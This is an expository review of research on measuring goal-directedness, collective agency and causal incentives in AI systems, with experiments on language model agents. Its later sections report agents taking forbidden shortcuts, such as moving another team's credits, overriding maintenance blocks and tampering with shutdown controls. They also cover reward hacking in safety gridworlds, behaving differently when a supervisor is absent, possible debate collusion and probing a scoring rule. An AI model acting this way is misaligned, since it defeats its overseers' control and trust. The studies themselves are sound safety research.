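To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was what the model would be expected to build if it fully used its abilities.

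They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with a gap small enough that it could have been chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

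The score compared a model's performance with what its separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the combined task, but scored very high because they did about as well as predicted.

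Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

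The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless about both would appear to be using its abilities fully. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might take too few measurements because it is pursuing that goal rather than because it lacks one.

### Newer models and other measures

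Later studies used different measures, so they can't show whether newer models would score higher with the blocks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, on mazes with a known shortest route. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. When the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

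They also examined whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong idea of the maze. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and found that 58% of the mistaken moves would have been optimal in the reconstructed maze. This suggests that some mistakes reflect poor information instead of a weak goal. But overall, the model's moves were easier to predict from the real maze than from the reconstruction, and attempts to change its behaviour by editing its internal activity mostly failed, so it's unclear how much the model relies on the reconstructed maze.

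In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a user's request whether or not it is safe, sensible or even possible. They gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer and 90 tasks designed to elicit this tendency. Another language model judged that the agents showed it in 81% of tasks on average. The rates ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 at 86%. The agents completed the undesirable action in only 41% of tasks, partly because the smaller models often failed at what they attempted.

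This is almost the opposite of what the block tasks measured. In one desktop task, the user asks for a script that tidies a folder, and the agent finds two. Agents often ran one without reading it and deleted all the files. Shayegani and colleagues count this as too much goal-directedness, but Everitt and colleagues would probably count it as too little, because the agent could have checked the script and didn't, like a model that measures each block only once.

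A looser measure is how often a model mentions its goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports that when models played the board game Risk, Gemini referred to the final objective in 58.5% of its written plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Turns with these references gained more territory (5.2 against 4.1 on average). But Gemini mentioned the objective more as it came closer to winning, so success may explain some of the references. The measure also misses any goal a model pursues without writing it down.

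### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples against the 2024 formula is a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering at random, and the formula gives both a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, but object that 0 is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 only means that the behaviour is no evidence for the goal, which seems right in a maze without cheese. They hope that adjusting for ability will solve such cases, but the 2025 formula would divide zero by zero here, because the mouse gains nothing even by using its abilities fully.

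Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread and rule out one of these goals, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a second mouse complicates the model. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the computation needed to find their best policies can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

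Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. However, this is weak evidence about other methods. Arghal and colleagues used a model's activity instead of its weights, and could recover roughly where its goal was in a maze.

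Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument. They say that calling something an agent requires four choices, which together they call a reference frame:

- **Where the system ends.** A learning program could include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers.
- **Whether it causes its own actions.** As the thermometer example showed, the answer can depend on which variables a researcher includes.
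- **What counts as a meaningful goal.** A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of keeping it at 20°C.
- **What counts as adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

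MEG deals with some of these examples once a researcher has chosen the variables. The rock has no options, so it scores 0. The broken thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the room at 20°C if it could have chosen other settings. To tell it apart from a working thermostat, the researcher would have to change the conditions and see whether the broken one responds.

The best reply to both papers is that the measure is useful even though it is relative to the goals being compared. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that measuring goal-directedness against candidate goals makes the interpretation explicit. Two people who disagree about the recommender's goal can both calculate that it scores 0.69 for clicks and 0.49 for polarising users. They can then check which goal better predicts the posts it shows to the next thousand users, and the result depends on the recommender's behaviour even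 though they chose the goals.

The critics' views are compatible with this reply. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose between reference frames by how well each one predicts or explains behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard don't think the measures are fundamentally misguided, and would accept them as practical tools if researchers stated their assumptions and used the measures only in suitable settings.

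A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. If researchers measured the recommender only against how long users stayed on the site, and its choice of posts didn't affect that, it would score 0 even while polarising most of its users. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

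## When several agents act as one (2026)

A researcher has to decide whether a system is one agent or several before measuring its goals. Many reinforcement learning programs combine a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will earn, with an actor, which picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use this **actor-critic** design to work out when a group of agents amounts to a single agent.

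### An incentive that neither part has

Their example lasts one step. The actor's action A changes the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. The critic's decision Q is a list of estimated rewards, one for each action. Each part has its own utility:

- The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the estimate for the action it chose.
- The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that estimate matches the reward.

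Under the single-agent criterion, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state only if a path runs from its decision, through the state, to its utility. The actor's decision affects the state, but the state doesn't affect the actor's utility. The state affects the critic's utility, but no arrow runs from the critic's estimates to the state. Neither part has this incentive, yet together they steer the world towards whichever state earns the most reward.

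Suppose the recommender works this way, and S records both the post a user saw and the opinion they formed. When media literacy lessons make the polarising post change fewer opinions, as in the earlier example, an accurate critic lowers its estimate for that post to 0.45 clicks and the actor switches to the neutral one. If the critic's estimates stayed the same, the lessons would not affect the actor's choice, so only the actor and critic together respond to how posts change opinions.

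Kenton and colleagues had already suggested drawing the pair as one agent that maximises reward but, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, didn't explain what justified this.

### When a simpler model is an abstraction

The justification is that the one-agent model is an **abstraction** of the two-agent model, meaning a simpler model that gives matching predictions under matching interventions. To compare two models in this way, a researcher has to specify three things:

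1. Which detailed variables each simple variable stands for. No detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, but the simple model can leave some out.
2. A function τ that translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
3. A function ω that translates interventions on the detailed model's mechanism variables into interventions on the simple model's.

The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

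P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

where V and V* are the variables of the detailed and simple models. In words, intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. The models must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the two models must produce the same set of predictions. In a **strong abstraction**, every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to at least one on the detailed model.

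The simple model of the actor-critic system is A → S → R, with the reward as the utility. It keeps the action, state and reward as they were and leaves out the critic. To prove that this is a strong abstraction, Jørgensen and colleagues consider two actions and two states. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The expected reward from action a is

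s_a × r₁ + (1 − s_a) × r₀

This is also the estimate that minimises the critic's squared error. The actor picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the action a single reward-maximising agent would choose. So the two models agree no matter how an experimenter changes the effects of actions or the rewards for states. In the simple model, a path runs from the action through the state to the utility, so the usual criterion now reveals the missing incentive.

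The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are correct for both actions, although the critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes. Suppose that after the lessons the critic correctly estimates 0.45 clicks for the polarising post but wrongly estimates 0.30 for the neutral one. The actor keeps choosing the polarising post, so the critic's mistake never lowers its utility. Each part maximises its own utility, but the pair does not maximise clicks. A real actor-critic system has to try other actions to correct such errors, so how closely it resembles a single reward-maximiser depends partly on how much it explores.

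Abstractions can also fail because the simple model leaves out too much. For example, a platform could remove either news reports or party advertisements to cut political posts by a tenth. If a simple model treats these as the same intervention but they affect users differently, its prediction can't match both effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, explain that most existing definitions of abstraction can't handle such cases, and propose a more general one that can.

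### Agents that share a goal

The actor and critic form one agent despite having different utilities, but two agents with the same utility may not form one. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents could also settle on 0, because neither would gain by switching alone. The one-agent model lacks this second equilibrium, so it is not an abstraction of the two-agent model. This is a reason to doubt the 2022 discovery method when it treats the person and robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a single agent because they share a utility.

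The result changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, an assumption the paper calls first mover rationality. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as a single agent. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another. This may matter especially for AI systems, which can interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters.

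### Ruling out a collective agent

In this framework, a variable is an agent if its decision rule is a rational way to pursue some utility, whatever the other rules in the model are. Every variable meets this definition if the utility is constant, because every action is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent **non-trivial** only if some change to the other rules makes it respond differently to the same observations.

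They prove one result that can rule out non-trivial agents in a simple model. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. A variable in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- **Fixed parts.** None of the detailed rules that the variable stands for responds to a change in any other rule.
- **No merging of inputs.** The translation never gives two different settings of the variable's direct causes the same value.

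The first condition expresses the main idea, which is that parts that never adapt can't form a whole that adapts. The second is necessary because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, suppose a filter deletes every post about immigration and none about tax, and a simple model labels both topics "political". If immigration's share of political posts rises from 20% to 80%, so does the share of "political" posts that the filter deletes. The filter seems to have become stricter, although its rule hasn't changed.

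Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide some assurance about AI debate. Debate relies on the two systems opposing each other, and it could fail if they colluded to pursue some goal other than honest argument. But this result offers little assurance about debaters in training, because they adapt to each other and to the judge, so the first condition fails whether or not they collude. If their rules are fixed after training, that condition holds, but they could still carry out a collusive strategy they had already learned. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and leave a fuller theory to later work.

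### Countries as agents

An exact abstraction may be too much to expect from a large group, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a one-agent model could approximate one. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries with populations from 99 to 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers lowered a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium between the countries.

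They then asked whether each country responded as a single agent with a utility of the same form would. If its coefficients are A, B and D, such an agent would choose

q = A / 2B − (D / B) × Q

For two of the three voting systems, they estimated D/B for each country from how it responded when only people in other countries changed their preferences. They also trained a neural network to turn the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They trained the network on 1,000 simulated interventions and tested the model on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted that the intervention would leave pollution levels unchanged.

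| Voting system | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

(The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.)

Under **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting**, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them an incentive to report honestly. The country chooses the level of pollution that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Ignoring the rest of the world, suppose a country has two citizens with utilities 6q − q² and 2q − q², where q is the level of pollution. The first prefers a level of 3 and the second prefers 1. Their total utility is 8q − 2q², so the country chooses 2, as a single person with that utility would. In general, the citizens' utilities add up to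 one of the same form, so the one-agent model is exact. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network's estimates.

Under **median voting**, a country behaves much like its median voter. But a different citizen may become the median voter when preferences change or other countries pollute more, so one fixed value of D/B may not describe the country exactly. The results show that it still comes close.

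Under the **random dictator** system, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The two-citizen country would choose either 3 or 1, so a prediction of 2 would always be wrong by 1. The choice of citizen affects the outcome much more than the intervention does, and the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other systems. The neural network can't predict from the citizens' preferences who the dictator will be, and it did worse than assuming no change.

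However, once a country has picked its dictator, it behaves exactly like one agent with the dictator's utility. The model fails because it can't predict which agent the country will act like. A high error may therefore mean only that the researcher's information doesn't determine the group's goal, even if the group has one on each occasion.

The two good results also don't show how much the assumption of agency helped, because the baseline doesn't account for the intervention. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. The agent model can also estimate how one country would react if another adopted a particular policy, without calculating what every citizen would do.

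### From voters to networks of AI systems

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept. It shows that researchers can measure how well a collective goal predicts a group's behaviour, and that the rules for combining individual choices affect the result. It provides no evidence about how often networks of AI systems become collective agents. In the simulation, the citizens' utilities are known and every vote ends in an equilibrium, whereas AI systems learning at the same time may cycle through strategies without settling. The framework doesn't describe the learning process. For complex systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating complete trained policies as the options in a smaller game and looking for abstractions of that game.

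There is some reason to expect AI groups to form collective agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that very capable agents could combine into entities, such as fully automated corporations, whose goals differ from those of their members. It leaves open how much a group of similar language models would gain by working together.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of language model agents is more than a collection of individuals. The agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about the group's future that is available only from several agents together.

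*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses groups of ten agents playing this game. Groups without special instructions showed synergy over time but coordinated little towards the target. Giving each agent a persona made the differences between agents stable, and another version also told them to think about what the others might do. According to the paper, performance improved only when the agents were both different from one another and well coordinated. Synergy alone isn't enough for collective agency in the causal sense, because agents can influence one another in complicated ways without their joint behaviour serving any goal.

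A group can also behave worse than its members without becoming an agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single language models with teams of the same model on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's published standards for behaviour less closely. For Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals.

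In the consulting teams, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that focused on narrow subtasks and lost sight of wider ethical constraints, and to well-behaved agents that failed to correct the others. Neither explanation requires the team to have a goal of its own, although from outside the team could look like one agent working around an obstacle. To test whether the team has such a goal, researchers could change which outcomes its actions led to and see whether a single utility function predicted how it adapted.

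### Joining separate decision models

Abstraction starts with a detailed model of the whole group, but researchers often have only models of its parts and need to combine them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this by representing each part as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes and pooling these probabilities. If two equally weighted parts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an outcome, averaging them gives 0.70. Logarithmic pooling instead takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.75.

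*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) instead joins the causal diagrams. The paper's models can have open inputs, which are variables they use without specifying where the values come from. A researcher joins two models by connecting an open input of one to a variable in the other. The shared variables are called the **bridge**. If each model supplies an input to the other, the researcher also has to check that the arrows don't form a loop.

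For example, one model covers a consumer who decides how much to spend this year and saves the rest. A second model takes those savings as an open input and covers next year's spending. Joining them at savings produces a decision model for both years, with all the decisions and utilities from both. The combined model is the same type as its parts, so a researcher can join it to a third.

Two joined models can't always be solved separately. Benthall and Lujan prove that they can be if the second model's decisions and observations d-separate the bridge from the second model's utilities. The best rule for next year then doesn't depend on this year's rule. The researcher can solve the second model for each possible value of the bridge, then use the results to solve the first. If each model has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 possible values, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead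 of 1,000,000.

The condition can fail when the past matters in more than one way. Suppose people who spend a lot this year get used to it and enjoy the same spending less next year. Savings then don't carry all the relevant information, so the bridge must also include this year's spending. The condition holds if the consumer takes both into account when choosing next year's spending, but it fails if they have forgotten what they spent, because the best choice may then depend on the spending habits that usually go with a given amount of savings.

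Benthall and Lujan also join a model to itself by using its results as inputs for the next period. Standard models of repeated decisions under uncertainty usually assume that the agent keeps track of everything relevant it has observed. In their models, memory is a variable like any other, so a model can include an agent that pays for more accurate memory, as a firm pays to store data.

Joining diagrams never removes an arrow, so any path that admits an instrumental control incentive remains, but joining can also create new paths. Suppose a recommender's posts affect both clicks and users' opinions, but opinions don't affect clicks. Its diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on opinion. A second model takes opinion as an open input and uses it to predict subscription income. If the joined model scores the recommender on both clicks and income, a path now runs from posts through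 opinion to utility. A designer therefore has to check the joined diagram for safety problems even if neither part showed one.

This method currently works only when one agent makes all the decisions. Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents for later work, so researchers can't yet use it to join a model of an actor to a model of its critic.

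## Whether trained AI systems follow the incentives the models predict (2025 to 2026)

Every criterion described so far assumes that an agent follows the best policy for the utility in its diagram. Trained systems may fall short of that policy or pursue a different goal. Several experiments in 2026 tested language models in situations where incentive analysis makes a prediction, and they provide some evidence on how much these departures matter.

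### Reward as a training signal

Part of the objection is about competence. The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers only to optimal policies, so it implies nothing about a system that performs well but not optimally. If manipulating users would add only 0.0001 clicks per post, the incentive exists, but training on noisy data would probably never find the manipulative policy.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against expecting even a capable, well-trained agent to seek reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the behaviour, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot may later work out what the button does,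 but thoughts about the button never led to reward, so its training gives it no reason to press the button itself.

Textbook theorems show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. One such algorithm, value iteration, spreads the value of a highly rewarding state back to every state that could lead to it. If taking a drug were rewarding enough, the resulting policy would send an agent across the world to get it. Real agents don't explore thoroughly enough for this to happen, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

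Training selects agents for high reward, which is another argument that they will seek reward, but the same selection can favour other aims. If a robot gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that try to maximise it.

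In the recommender example, Turner's account and the incentive analysis give the same prediction about the polarising post, because it earned clicks throughout training. Their predictions differ if the recommender discovers it could edit the click counter. If its utility is the number on the counter, the diagram has a path from its actions through the counter to its utility, so the analysis finds an incentive to influence the counter. On Turner's account, a recommender that never edited the counter in training would probably leave it alone.

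Even so, Turner's argument relies on a kind of incentive analysis. He thinks the robot would leave the button alone partly because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and it would then put away less trash. This is a claim about the best policy for a given utility, with tidiness in the utility node instead of reward. An agent that uses current-reward optimisation protects its reward function for the same reason. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the graphical criteria, but it means developers can't assume that the utility is the reward they used in training. They would have to find out what the system came to care about.

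Turner's post covers a particular family of learning algorithms. He hadn't yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now train many agents. He also expected intelligent agents to place some secondary value on reward. One reader agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted that they depart from pure optimisation in the ways Turner described. The reader also noted that training typically finds policies that earn a lot of reward.

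### Whether capability closes the gap

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that its predictions should improve as systems do. The model of an imperfect agent used earlier to score goal-directedness shows why. Such an agent picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain))

where the gain is the difference in expected utility and β measures competence. The polarising post earns 0.23 more clicks than the neutral one. The recommender therefore chooses it 56% of the time at β = 1, 91% at β = 10 and almost always at β = 100. If the gain were only 0.0001 clicks, a recommender with β = 100 would choose almost at random, but one with β = 10,000 would pick the better post 73% of the time. A more competent system acts on weaker incentives, so a warning that looks like a false alarm for one system may come true for its successor.

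Carey considers a related argument based on a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt. According to the theorem, an agent that achieves its goals across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. That structure would include the paths used in the graphical criteria. But Carey points out that real systems cope with only some changes, so they may not have learned the whole structure. The structure they have learned may also be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

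Both arguments are about competence, so they don't answer Turner. A robot that became extremely good at tidying would follow the incentives in a diagram with tidiness as its utility, even if its developers had carefully drawn a diagram with reward as its utility.

Carey's thesis contains no experiments with AI systems, and he concedes several other weaknesses. A designer may know too little about cause and effect to draw the graph, or may have enough data to measure safety or fairness directly without one. Some situations don't fit a fixed graph and are easier to represent as a tree of possible events.

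The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure. The definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives compare what happens under two different decisions or interventions in the same situation, and no experiment can observe both. Designers would need extra assumptions to estimate it, and the 2024 theorem doesn't help, because it shows only that agents know the effects of interventions. Carey suggests that the need for so much causal knowledge may explain why only a handful of later projects had used these concepts in practical experiments.

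### Shortcuts in realistic tasks

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often language models break rules when doing so helps them finish a task. Their experiment changes which actions lead to success, so it comes close to testing the graphical criteria, although that was not its aim.

They built seven simulated workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a budget shortfall is about to slow down a team's cloud services. The agent can scale the services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can submit a job from an account it isn't supposed to use, override a maintenance block, or tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine. The prompt doesn't point out the shortcut, so the agent has to find it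 among the files and tools.

Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had taken the shortcut.

| Condition | Runs with shortcut (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
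| Baseline, but someone is monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

(The paper states the first and last counts. The others follow from the differences and the total that it reports.)

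Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including 18 in which the rules allowed it. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, the rate was 2.0%.

A diagram of these tasks has two paths from the agent's decision to success, one through the official procedure and one through the shortcut. Making the shortcut useless removed the second path, and the rate fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. Blocking the official procedure left only the shortcut, and the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Incentive analysis predicts the direction of both changes.

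Higher stakes had no effect, which also fits, since multiplying a utility by ten doesn't change which policy is best. But this result would be surprising if the agents were weighing success against following the rules, because higher stakes should then have led some of them to take the shortcut.

The size of the effects fits the analysis less well. An agent whose only goal was to finish the task would take any shortcut it could find whenever the official route was blocked. These agents took one less than a fifth of the time. A diagram with task completion as the only utility would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

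In these results, more capable models also did not consistently follow such incentives more closely. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the shortcut in 17.3% and 16.7% of runs and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. In one run of the blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

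In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ways to reduce the violations, using the two Gemini models on three tasks. When the official route was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tried three remedies separately: a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, a statement of the task's rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting the obstacle, whose use counted as completing the task. Each remedy reduced the number to 4 of 18.

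The reporting tool and the other two measures worked equally well, although 18 runs are too few to detect small differences. A diagram based on task completion would predict that only the reporting tool helps, because only it gives the agent a new path to success. The diagram could explain the result only if its utility also included following the rules, with a weight that depends on how prominent they are. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the reporting tool only after it had overridden the maintenance block and finished the job.

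Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three language models audit the 86 cases, and the audit confirmed a shortcut in 83. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before breaking them or using the permitted shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the agents were planning against the user, and the behavior looks more like improvising around an obstacle. They also caution that the effect of blocking the official route may be specific to how these tasks work.

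### The safety gridworlds revisited

The workplace tasks tested models that developers had already trained. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also trained models themselves, so they knew exactly what reward those models had received. They adapted the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles that Leike and others published in 2017. Some of these puzzles have both a visible reward for the agent and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

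They first tested four existing models without training them on the puzzles or describing the goal. In one puzzle, a short route crosses a square where the agent loses visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points either way. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.1 points but a hidden score of 13.4.

Çağatan and Zhao treat this as gaming the reward, but the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that maximised the visible reward would have a response incentive on the supervisor's presence, and would take the long route when the supervisor was there. The models therefore weren't following the incentive, even though they behaved in a way the designers didn't want.

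Good scores could also be misleading. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the square that shuts it down for an object to collect and walked into it, which earned it a nearly perfect hidden score. The true causal graph can't predict that behaviour, because the model was acting on a different graph.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The training method runs four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that do better than the others. Before training, all the models did badly on both scores.

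- **Boat race.** The agent should complete laps of a track, and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0.
- **Absent supervisor.** The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of visible reward and a hidden score of 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25.
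- **Island navigation.** The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and the visible reward matches what the designers want. All but the largest model learned to walk into the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and drowning quickly costs fewer points than wandering around. One run of the largest model reached the goal reliably.

The boat race is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it seems. Without training on the puzzle, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24 points of visible reward, barely more than the loop earns. Çağatan and Zhao call the laps optimal, but the visible reward gave the models little reason to prefer them to the loop.

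The supervisor puzzle offers some support for the reply about capability. The maximum visible reward is about 40, so the largest model had probably learned to avoid the penalty when the supervisor was present and take the short route when it was absent, as an optimal agent would. The smaller models hadn't learned to do this. However, Çağatan and Zhao stopped this run early because of its cost, before training had converged.

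Island navigation is the clearest case for the objection. The designers specified the reward correctly, and a diagram would predict that the agent seeks the goal, but most of the trained models drowned. Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration. They argue that the models are capable enough to find some reward immediately, and training reinforces that strategy before they have tried a better one.

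Neither separate credit for each step nor a longer record of past moves helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing, while a larger one made the models incoherent. This fits Turner's account, in which an agent's habits depend on what it happened to do when it was rewarded, even if another policy would have earned more reward.

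### Telling agents about incentives

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* uses "incentive" differently, to mean a contract that gives a long-running agent more resources or authority when it has performed well. Its main experiment had 240 runs, using two language models and 60 tasks with checkable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing how the system allocated resources raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

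The first result is similar to the finding that higher stakes didn't lead to more shortcuts. However, encouragement did improve Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers in the earlier block-stacking experiment. The second result doesn't show that the models responded to an incentive, since a better model or more time to think would improve results whatever the agent's goal.

The paper also reports a simulation in which the full contract cut the rate at which agents gamed their evaluation from 33.3% to 11.5%. But the simulation's equations specify how the agent responds to incentives, so it can't show whether language models respond the same way.

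### Looking for the scoring rule

An agent can also have a reason to investigate how it is scored. For example, an agent taking a test might leave its assigned environment to find out how the scoring program works.

A diagram can show what the agent might gain. Let K be the scoring rule, D₁ the agent's early actions, I what it learns about the rule, D₂ the work it submits and U its score. The path is

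D₁ → I → D₂ → U

with further arrows from K to I and from K to U. Knowing the scoring rule would help the agent choose what to submit, so the rule has value of information for D₂. Because the agent's early actions affect what it learns, the graph also admits an instrumental control incentive on that information.

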